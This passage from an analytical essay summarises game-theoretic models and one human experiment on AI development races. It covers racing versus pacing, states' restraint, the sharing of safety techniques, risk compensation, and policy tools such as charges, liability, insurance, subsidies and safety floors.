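- **Between that and $(1-g)\alpha$, they may do either.** Both would usually earn more by pacing, but against a rival that always races, each does best to race too.
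- **Above $(1-g)\alpha$, perpetual racing breaks down.** A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Pacing remains an equilibrium.

In the middle region, firms can end up with an outcome that both dislike. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, this region covers hazards from 0.5 to 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this region, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

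Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If $g$ rises to 0.8, the middle region runs from 0.2 to 0.4, so firms facing a hazard of 0.45, which previously could only race, can now only pace. Fiercer rivalry, meaning a higher $\beta$, lowers only the first limit, because firms gain less from racing together. This makes restraint possible at lower levels of hazard, whereas in Gan's model a stronger contest always speeds labs up. The results differ because firms here can respond to each other, though they may still settle on racing.

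Firms also prefer to keep racing if they are already far above the threshold, because they would lose too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to danger in the meantime.

Firms often have stronger models inside the company than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a lag $L$. A firm can then race unseen and build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the other responds. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the same values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest lag that still allows pacing about seven times as long. Above the upper limit, firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

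Openness about capability helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it could make matters worse in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In the latter two, rivals choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns the race is close can only respond by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use the same knowledge to respond to a rival that stops cooperating, and the prospect of that response deters it. Frontier developers release models often enough to respond to each other, which favours openness. In a final sprint, they might not have time to respond, and openness could then make matters worse.

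The safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a pause in capability research never delays safety. This assumption favours restraint if some safety knowledge can come only from studying stronger models.

### Fewer firms with more resources

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn published another model of the race in 2026, in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed, which brings advanced AI sooner and makes harm more likely.

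Their more surprising result is that when there are only a few firms, giving them more resources may make AI safer, because the firms can then put more into safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power are a common proposal for slowing the race, but a policy that lowers both the number of competitors and the computing power each one has could do some harm along with the good.

Firms may also keep racing to build advanced AI when their expected losses exceed their expected gains. Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 60. Each has a 25 per cent chance of winning without a catastrophe, so its expected gain is 25 and its expected loss is 30. A firm that withdraws while its rival carries on gives up the expected gain of 25 and still expects to lose 30. Neither withdraws, although both would be better off if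 neither raced.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm's restraint. They find that if a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all may gain. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what each lab is worth without it, and by speeding up if it is less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value. There is no good estimate of the actual prize, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a company that slows down would lead its rivals to slow down or speed up.

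### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

All this theory assumes that rivals calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game ended at random after at least five rounds, and the company that had gone further won a prize of 100.

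Winners who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had done so, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round would keep the money only one time in ten.

The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and those who had accepted bigger gambles in a separate test were not noticeably more likely to choose unsafe development.

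The result in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis and is fragile. Among pairs who had both just played safe, a participant who was one step ahead had about 26 per cent lower odds of taking a risk next. This difference was barely significant in one version of the full analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in the other ($p=0.113$). Among participants who had just taken a risk while their opponent played safe, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to take another.

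A more robust exploratory finding is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. For a participant who was level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. The analysis can't establish that the opponent's choice caused this, because both players' choices depend on what happened earlier in the game. Still, the finding is more consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals respond to each other than with models in which rivals choose only once.

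The experiment did not measure externalities, because an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. The players were also individuals risking small sums, whereas a developer has a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect.

### Can states restrain themselves?

Self-interest can favour restraint between states too, although competition between them is often the strongest reason people give for not slowing down. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A state that is far behind gains little from taking a risk that it would share.

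Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same logic in nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build them, but everyone knew how far ahead the nuclear powers were, and both countries stayed out of the race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave them reasons to stay out, since it offered help with civilian technology and breaking it risked retaliation.

Fudenberg and Koh built their model for firms, but they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Governments may be better placed for restraint than companies. A company can lose no more than its own value in a disaster, while a government may also count the lives and incomes of its citizens, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting such losses makes pacing easier to sustain. They also find that patience favours pacing, and a state can be more patient than a company that has to satisfy investors.

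Hostility and secrecy work against restraint between states. In the models with enmity, a state that fears its rival's victory almost as much as a disaster will accept a great deal of danger to prevent that victory. States may also misjudge how close the race is. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The case for restraint is therefore strongest when the danger is clearly shared and each side can see what the other is doing, but there is little evidence that these conditions hold for AI.

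### What would misuse abroad and safety spillovers change?

In all the theoretical models, the disaster hurts the racers themselves, which is their reason for restraint. Misuse abroad may not harm them at all. For example, Fudenberg and Koh's firms with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$ race when the hazard is 0.3, because that is below the first limit of 0.5. If their progress also harmed people elsewhere as much as a further hazard of 0.5 would, the total would be 0.8 and pacing would be better overall. The firms would still race, because they consider only the hazard of 0.3 to themselves. An agreement between them wouldn't help, since racing is also their joint optimum.

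Gan's comparison can take in outsiders with a rough extension. Let $V$ be the value of a month and let $k$ be what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe, as a multiple of what the labs would lose. Each month of delay also costs outsiders $b$ in benefits that arrive later and spares them $u$ in misuse, both as percentages of the labs' combined stake. A planner who counts everyone accepts another month if

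$$(1+k)V\geq\rho+b-u.$$

With all three new terms at zero, this is the labs' common rule and development takes 69 months. If $b$ is 4 and $u$ is 1.5, the hurdle rises to 2.75 per cent and the best speed takes about 37 months. If outsiders also have ten times as much to lose in a catastrophe as the labs do, the hurdle for $V$ falls back to 0.25 per cent and the best speed again takes 69 months. Racing to finish in 18 months would then be right only if outsiders lost about 90 per cent of the labs' combined stake from each month of delay, after subtracting the misuse it prevented. Under Gan's baseline, the weight on a catastrophe affects the best speed more than misuse does.

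Safety spillovers from capability research could greatly weaken the case for delay. In Gan's model, waiting is valuable because safety knowledge grows with time. If it grew only with capability, a slower lab would reach each capability level with no more safety knowledge and would be exposed to danger for longer, so there would be no reason to slow down, even under the common rule.

The effect on Fudenberg and Koh's firms is easier to work out. Let the safety threshold rise at speed $g+wa$, where $a$ is the speed of the leading firm and $w$ is the safety knowledge that each unit of its research produces. The fastest safe pace is then

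$$a=\frac{g}{1-w}.$$

With $g=0.4$, this pace is 0.4 without spillovers and 0.5 when $w=0.2$. If $g+w$ reached 1, firms could develop at full speed without outpacing safety. But the threshold protects people from misuse only if every sufficiently capable developer applies the new knowledge, so spillovers could justify a faster pace when the risk is loss of control and a slower one when the risk is misuse.

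Spillovers also give rivals reasons for restraint. A developer that relies on another's safety techniques has a reason not to provoke that developer into keeping them secret, and two states whose models can harm each other's citizens can each threaten to race if the other does. Countries without a frontier developer cannot make that threat, so even a stable truce between the leading rivals might not change how much misuse those countries suffer.

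## When do leaders share safety techniques, and can sharing raise total risk?

A developer that invents a safety technique can publish it, share it with chosen rivals or keep it secret. Sharing benefits the developer if it prevents a disaster at a rival that would hurt the whole industry, for instance because customers would lose trust in AI or a government would restrict it. But sharing can also hurt the developer by making the rival's product better or getting it to market sooner.

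Suppose a technique would lower the chance of a disaster at a rival by 2 percentage points, and such a disaster would cost the developer 500 million dollars. Sharing the technique is then worth 10 million dollars to the developer. The developer shares it if the rival would use it to win 4 million dollars of the developer's business, but not if the rival would win 15 million. Now suppose the disaster would also cost people outside the industry 2 billion dollars. Sharing would save them 40 million dollars on average, but this doesn't change the developer's decision.

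Leaders who want to avoid a common disaster have reason to share techniques that prevent rare, severe harm and that customers hardly notice, such as a test for whether a model could help to make a biological weapon. Commercial rivalry discourages them from sharing anything customers would pay for, such as a way to make an AI agent harder to hijack or a filter that blocks fewer legitimate users. Even a technique that customers never notice can strengthen a rival. In the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, competitors split their spending between safety and performance, so cheaper safety would free money for performance.

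A rival's failure doesn't always hurt a developer. If a competitor's chatbot gives bad medical advice, its customers may switch to the developer's product. An attack on a foreign hospital may not hurt any developer if nobody finds out which model the attackers used. The incentive to share safety techniques is therefore weak for much of the misuse that happens abroad, unless it is bad enough to provoke a reaction against the whole industry.

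States sometimes share safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

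### Trading technology for restraint

A leader may also share technology to persuade a rival to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that accumulate knowledge about AI, with one starting ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier may bring transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The first state to reach it gains, the other loses, and the race ends.

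Under one deal studied as an alternative to racing, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

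Whether the deal holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal, or give up without one. When they are worth more, the laggard would rather do research than get nothing, however far behind it is. The leader will then share only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it or if the laggard's failures would be very harmful. But a laggard that is too close would rather try to win than accept a deal.

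In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a period of research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, split equally if both states have it, so the leader gives up 0.45 per period for each one it shares. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. A deal is possible only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share. If the loser loses only 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier, because the leader has more to lose from a race.

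Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader pulls further ahead every year and has less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may reject the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal.

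Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive poor monitoring. In one extension, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The deal can still work, for example when transformative AI is far off or failures are very harmful. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. This deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has discovered nothing new for a while from one that is cheating.

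One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other states objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with the weapons and countries without. The two powers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

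The treaty is mixed evidence for sharing. Security guarantees also kept countries from building weapons, and some historians deny that the United States meant the treaty as a trade. Stafford and Trager cite research showing that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of those studies finds that signing the treaty makes this less likely. Offering civilian technology seems to have helped persuade countries to join an agreement, but sharing it without an agreement seems to have been risky.

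A leader in AI probably has less to offer than the nuclear powers did. Chinese developers already learn from published methods and from distillation, so in a trade they would give up a chance of winning for some knowledge they could get anyway. The model also assumes that technology the leader has tested is safe in the laggard's hands. This assumption is reasonable for many accidents but not for misuse, because the recipient may guard the technology badly.

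### Safety research between rival states

Rivals can also cooperate on safety research without any promise to stop racing. Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of doing so:

- The research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It may help the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It may reveal other secrets that matter to national security.
- It may give a partner the chance to do deliberate damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

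They apply these risks to four research areas and consider cooperation less challenging in the first two areas in the table than in the other two.

| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting incidents | States may push for standards that favour their own companies |
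| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or testing software | It may also serve capability research or misuse |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon | The tests may contain sensitive information about weapons |

Good design can reduce some of these risks. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. AI inspectors could likewise check one agreed claim and learn little else. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

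The comparison of the four areas covers their risks but not their benefits, so the least risky area may not be the most useful. Protocols are fairly safe to share, largely because they record what all sides already know. They may help more developers use existing techniques, but they add few new ones.

AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, are well placed for this kind of exchange because they have no products to protect, though their governments may still worry about helping a rival state. The British and American institutes have tested models together. An international network of institutes has run a pilot exercise with two testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues think such high-level tools probably reveal nothing sensitive.

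Several of their other proposals would suit these institutes too. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should receive which details. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. Countries could also develop common criteria for judging companies' safety frameworks, and ways to check that a developer protects its model weights without seeing the weights. Test questions about biological weapons are more sensitive, but an institute could report that a model had failed such a test without sharing the questions.

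### When safety encourages risk

A rival that adopts a shared safety technique may respond by taking more risk, which can offset the technique's safety benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect, by making some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

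Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of this problem in 2022. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes it alongside an interactive version. Each developer chooses how well its AI performs, and higher performance means less safety. The steepness of this trade-off measures how much safety a developer gives up for extra performance. The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which further gains are too expensive to pursue. A safety breakthrough makes the trade-off less steep, so developers can increase safety without losing performance, or increase performance without losing safety.

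A simplified illustration shows what rivalry does to that choice. Two developers choose capabilities $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the chance that they avoid a disaster is $e^{-(C_1+C_2)/S}$, where $S$ measures how much everyone knows about safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total capability. The winner gets 1, the loser gets $1-\eta$, and both get 0 after a disaster. The first developer's expected payoff is

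$$e^{-(C_1+C_2)/S}\left(1-\eta+\eta\,\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}\right),$$

and in equilibrium each developer chooses a capability of $\eta S/(4-2\eta)$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $S=3$, each chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 28 per cent. If a breakthrough doubles $S$ and they keep to 0.5, the chance falls to 15 per cent. But they don't keep to 0.5. Each moves to 1, and the chance of disaster is 28 per cent again.

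If 1 is also the performance boundary, the next breakthrough does help. Doubling $S$ again, to 12, lowers the chance of disaster to 15 per cent because developers cannot respond by raising performance further. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the full model, where small improvements may achieve nothing until developers reach the boundary. In this model, safety research is most useful when developers are already going as fast as they can.

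A safety improvement can also raise total risk. In the model by Trager and colleagues, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

### How one developer can overcompensate

*Notes on risk compensation* reaches the same result by another route, with a single developer and no rivals. The developer's expected payoff is

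$$e^{-C/S}(C+k),$$

where $k$ is how much better the developer considers a world without its AI than a disaster. The best choice is $C=S-k$, or zero if $S$ is below $k$. The table uses $k=1$ and assumes that capability can't go above 3.

| Safety knowledge $S$ | Capability chosen | Chance of disaster | Chance if capability were 1 | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 63% | 1.0 |
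| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 22% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 31% | 12% | 2.7 |
| 16 | 3 | 17% | 6% | 3.3 |

At first, better safety knowledge ($S$) makes a disaster more likely. When $S$ is 1, the AI is so dangerous that the developer doesn't use it at all. When $S$ is 4, the developer uses as much capability as it can and accepts a 53 per cent chance of disaster. Beyond that level, the developer has no more capability to add, so further safety work lowers the risk.

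Total risk rises here if the developer has something to lose ($k$ is positive) and safety concerns keep its capability well below the level it would otherwise choose. Doubling $S$ lets the developer double capability at the same risk. But as the possible gain grows, the value of the world as it is becomes a smaller part of what is at stake, so the developer accepts more risk.

Aviation probably went through both phases. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

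The developer's expected payoff (last column) rises in every row, including the two in which a disaster becomes more likely, so a developer may want a technique that makes everyone else less safe. In those two rows, people who share the danger but get little from the AI are worse off.

### States that deploy too early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar effect between states that can wait until they understand a technology better. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge may improve at the end of the period, and the technology is safe once that knowledge reaches the highest of three levels. Each state's utility falls by 1 if there is a disaster, and by less if it loses the race.

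In one example, the penalty for losing is 0.3, one state leads by one level, and the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk each time a state deploys it. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model using the paper's other values.

| Risk of the most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, they deploy the weaker version | 4% |
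| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most capable version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most capable version they have | 17% |

Reducing the risk of the most capable version from 21 to 16 per cent raises the total risk from 4 to 16 per cent. Even if that version's risk falls to just above 5 per cent, the lowest value this example allows, the total risk is about 5 per cent, which is still higher than at the start. These totals are best cases because the calculation assumes that the states settle on the least risky equilibrium available.

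The effect is weaker between bitter enemies. If the penalty for losing is 0.6 instead of 0.3, states will use the most capable version even when it is more dangerous, so a safety improvement is more likely to lower the total risk. For a similar reason, sharing knowledge with a laggard can lower risk, even though it makes the race closer. A hostile state that is somewhat behind may gamble on a technology it barely understands, but if it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. If the laggard is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have a real chance, helping it catch up raises the risk.

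The advice to researchers is to consider when to share as well as whether to. An incremental safety result might persuade states to field fully autonomous weapons they have so far held back for fear of mistakes. In that case, it may be better to wait until researchers can make the weapons much safer, or to work on the safety of a less powerful alternative. For AI developers, waiting has a drawback that the model leaves out, because some of them will release their systems with or without the improvement.

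### Does this apply to frontier AI?

Safety work can make developers less cautious only if safety concerns are holding them back. In the discussion of *Notes on risk compensation*, one commenter doubted that they were and thought AI development might continue at full speed regardless. Safety work would then be beneficial, with no loss of caution to offset it. The reply was that developers would probably show more restraint as AI became more powerful and dangerous.

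Since then, Anthropic has limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, and Z.ai has delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. If Anthropic had had a safeguard it trusted, it might have sold Mythos Preview to everyone. The wider release would have brought more benefits but also more attempts at misuse, so total harm could have risen or fallen. Risk compensation is therefore a realistic concern for the strongest cyber models, but it matters less for the many models that developers already sell without such limits.

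Measured safety improvements in other fields usually have some of the intended effect. Many studies since Peltzman's have found little or no risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they are better protected. The evidence for it is strong, however, in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Racing drivers gain a lot from going slightly faster, so they resemble rival AI developers more than ordinary drivers do. The studies can also miss slow responses, because people need time to notice that something has become safer.

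The race models also suggest that labs only partly offset safety gains by moving faster. In Gan's model, labs speed up when they spend more on safety research, but their total risk still falls. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress can even lead firms to slow down, because they then give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace.

Developers choose capability based on how much safety they believe they have. Suppose that $S$ is 2 in the one-developer example, but a misleading benchmark leads the developer to believe it is 4. The developer then chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and because $S$ is still 2, the chance of disaster doubles from 39 to 78 per cent. Sharing a technique with exaggerated claims about it could therefore do more harm than sharing nothing. A good evaluation can reduce risk by revealing a danger that the developer had underestimated.

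Some safety techniques give developers little reason to speed up. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends work that greatly improves the safety of the system a developer already planned to release, but not of the more powerful one it was holding back. Modeling Cooperation finds that safety improvements reduce risk when they don't carry over to higher performance. One example is a fix for a fault in a single existing model. A general method for controlling models of any strength gives developers more reason to speed up, though it may be worth far more if they have reached the performance boundary.

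Modeling Cooperation adds that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk, as can helping the laggard when the leader is at the boundary. The best policy may therefore be to share with only some rivals, which would be hard to arrange even without competition law.

Developers also have no reason to respond when a harm they ignore shrinks. In the three-country model, a developer does the same amount of capability research however much harm it causes abroad, so if it installs a filter that protects foreign hospitals, the hospitals keep the whole benefit. But such a developer has little reason to install the filter. If a regulator requires the filter for release, the developer has a reason to install it, though a better filter then also brings the release forward.

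### The value of a spillover after compensation

A safety spillover is therefore worth its direct benefit minus the harm from any extra risk that adopters take. The extra capability may also bring benefits of its own, which count against that harm. Let $\rho$ be the share of the direct benefit that remains lost after this adjustment. With adoption rate $p$ and full direct benefit $\hat{s}$, the safety benefit to each other country becomes

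$$s=p\,\hat{s}\,(1-\rho),$$

and developers do too much capability research when

$$p<\frac{h+r/(n-1)}{\hat{s}\,(1-\rho)},$$

as long as $\rho$ is below 1. In the earlier example with $\hat{s}=5$, $h=2$ and no contest, the threshold was 0.4. If compensation cancels half the benefit, it rises to 0.8. If compensation cancels more than 60 per cent, developers do too much research even if everyone adopts every technique.

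If $\rho$ is above 1, wider adoption raises total risk. With an adoption rate of 0.6 and no compensation, the safety benefit is 3 and the optimum is 12 units of research, as in the first case of the three-country model. With $\rho=1.2$, the benefit becomes a loss of 0.6 and the optimum falls to 4.8, while developers still choose 10. Losses that large are unlikely across safety research as a whole, but plausible for a technique whose main effect is to let developers release a dangerous model they would otherwise withhold.

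## Which policies could correct the errors?

A policy corrects an error only if it changes the decision that causes the error. Developers who ignore misuse abroad need to pay for it, through a charge on capability research or legal liability for the damage. If developers ignore the value of their safety research to others, they need a subsidy or a fund that all developers contribute to. Rules on access and security can keep a capable model away from people who would misuse it or strip out its safeguards. A common limit on how fast developers advance can remove the reward for getting ahead.

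### How large should a charge be?

Suppose the governments in the three-country model agree to charge developers $t$ for each unit of capability research. A unit is then worth $a+r-t$ to the developer, and developers choose the social optimum if

$$t=r+(n-1)(h-s).$$

The charge equals the contest gain plus the net harm to other countries. In the case with $s=3$, $h=2$ and $r=3$, it is $3+2(2-3)=1$, and developers who pay it do 12 units instead of 13. Without the contest, the charge would be −2, so governments should pay developers 2 per unit to do more.

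A charge for misuse alone would make the outcome worse in this case. Each unit of research does harm of 4 in the other two countries combined, and a charge of 4 would cut research to 9 units. The joint loss would rise from 1.5 to 13.5, because developers would pay for the harm and still get nothing for the larger safety benefit. A government therefore can't base the charge only on evidence of misuse.

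A single rate also fails when developers differ. In the earlier example, three developers each choose 10 units, but the best amounts are 16, 4 and 10. The right charges are −6, 6 and 0, while the best uniform rate is zero, which leaves all three choices unchanged.

### Why one instrument can't correct several errors

The economist Jan Tinbergen pointed out that a government generally needs at least as many policy instruments as targets. A flat charge on capability research alone gives developers no reason to do more safety research. The table uses the earlier example, in which each unit of safety research makes capability research less harmful.

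| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Net benefit per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1 | 48.5 |
| Charge of 3 on capability research | 10 | 1 | 53 |
| Liability for all harm abroad | 8.4 | 2.4 | 57.6 |
| Subsidy of 13 on safety research | 13 | 3.2 | 62.6 |
| Charge of 1 on capability research and subsidy of 12 on safety research | 12 | 3 | 63 |

Liability does better than the flat charge because a developer with better safeguards pays less, so it affects both kinds of research. Developers still do too little of each, since nobody rewards them for safety spillovers. The policy in the last row reaches the optimum but needs outside money, because each developer pays 12 in charges and receives 36 in subsidies.

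Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a charge on developers that would not require a government. A voluntary matchmaker would help developers share data and computing power, charge them for the extra danger of bringing powerful AI sooner, and spend the money on alignment research. If a deal brought a release forward by half a year, and this made a disaster costing 100 billion dollars 9 percentage points more likely, the fee would be 9 billion dollars. Two developers who gained 50 billion dollars from the deal would be willing to pay it.

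If the disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars, the fee would be 900 billion and the two developers would refuse. Refusing is the right outcome for the deal, but it leaves the research fund empty while both developers keep racing separately. Kapelko also shows that the scheme fails if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable.

### Liability and insurance

Liability works only if victims can prove which developer's model caused the damage and the developer can afford to pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it would owe. Suppose a developer worth 50 billion dollars runs a 1 per cent risk of causing damage of 500 billion. The expected damage is 5 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is 0.5 billion. A safeguard that costs 1 billion and halves the risk would prevent 2.5 billion of expected damage but save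 the developer only 0.25 billion.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the full 500 billion would charge at least 5 billion without the safeguard and could charge half as much with it, so the developer would install the safeguard. This assumes that the insurer could pay such a claim and tell whether the safeguard works.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh the added carelessness. Insurance is most promising for catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. For small product faults, customers and courts already put pressure on the company.

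The paper therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. They would have to use a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together, and not one that a single company owns to cover only itself. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Even if the mandate worked as intended, it would do little for a single foreign hospital whose attackers used an unidentified model.

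*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, recommends settling liability for misuse in legislation instead of waiting for the courts. It also considers how far customer demand could substitute for regulation. Governments and businesses tend to be cautious buyers, so a developer that depends on them has more reason to invest in safety. Consumers know less about the risks, and a model used only internally has no customers. CNAS therefore wants developers to tell the government about severe risks from internal use too. But even cautious buyers have little reason to pay more for a model that is harder to misuse against third parties.

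### Who should get a subsidy?

Developers already pay for some safety research jointly. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, runs an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. Such a fund corrects the shortfall in safety research only if members give more than they would have spent on it anyway, and each member would still prefer the others to pay.

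A government that subsidizes safety has to choose the recipient carefully. Tsoy analyzes a supply chain in which an AI provider and the firms that build products on its model can both invest in safety. While the firms are still investing, a modest subsidy to the provider doesn't change total safety investment, because the firms cut back by as much as the provider adds. A subsidy to the firms raises the total. Once the provider invests so much that the firms stop, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total. Larger fines for accidents increase safety investment in either case, but they also cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

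Many governments subsidise computing power, which developers can use for safety or for capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who divide their computing power between the two and compete on performance. If a developer doubles both parts, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

$$2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and $\theta$ measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. If $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and a developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, doubling its computing power lowers that chance to 8.5 per cent when $\theta=0.5$ but raises it to almost 14 per cent when $\theta=2$.

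When developers are alike, cheaper computing power makes them safer only if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$. Above that threshold, a tax on computing power would reduce the danger. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely.

Subsidising only one developer can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on the amount. Unless the trade-off is weak, a small subsidy raises the risk because the developer uses much of it to compete. A very large one lowers the risk because rivals can no longer keep up and the developer can concentrate on safety. Favouring the more cautious developer helps if it is far more cautious than its rivals, but often does harm if the difference is small. Most real subsidies would probably be too small to stop rivals from keeping up, and one large enough to do so would create something close to a monopoly.

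### When a safety floor lowers safety

Governments can also require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a setting in which a developer builds a general model and a specialist firm adapts it, for instance for medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. In this setting, a minimum that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no minimum.

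For example, using their cost functions, suppose the product earns 2 for each unit of safety, the two companies split this equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the product's safety reaches 1. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must add the full 0.9 to stay in business. The developer saves its costs and loses little revenue this way, so it adds nothing, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

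| Safety floor | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
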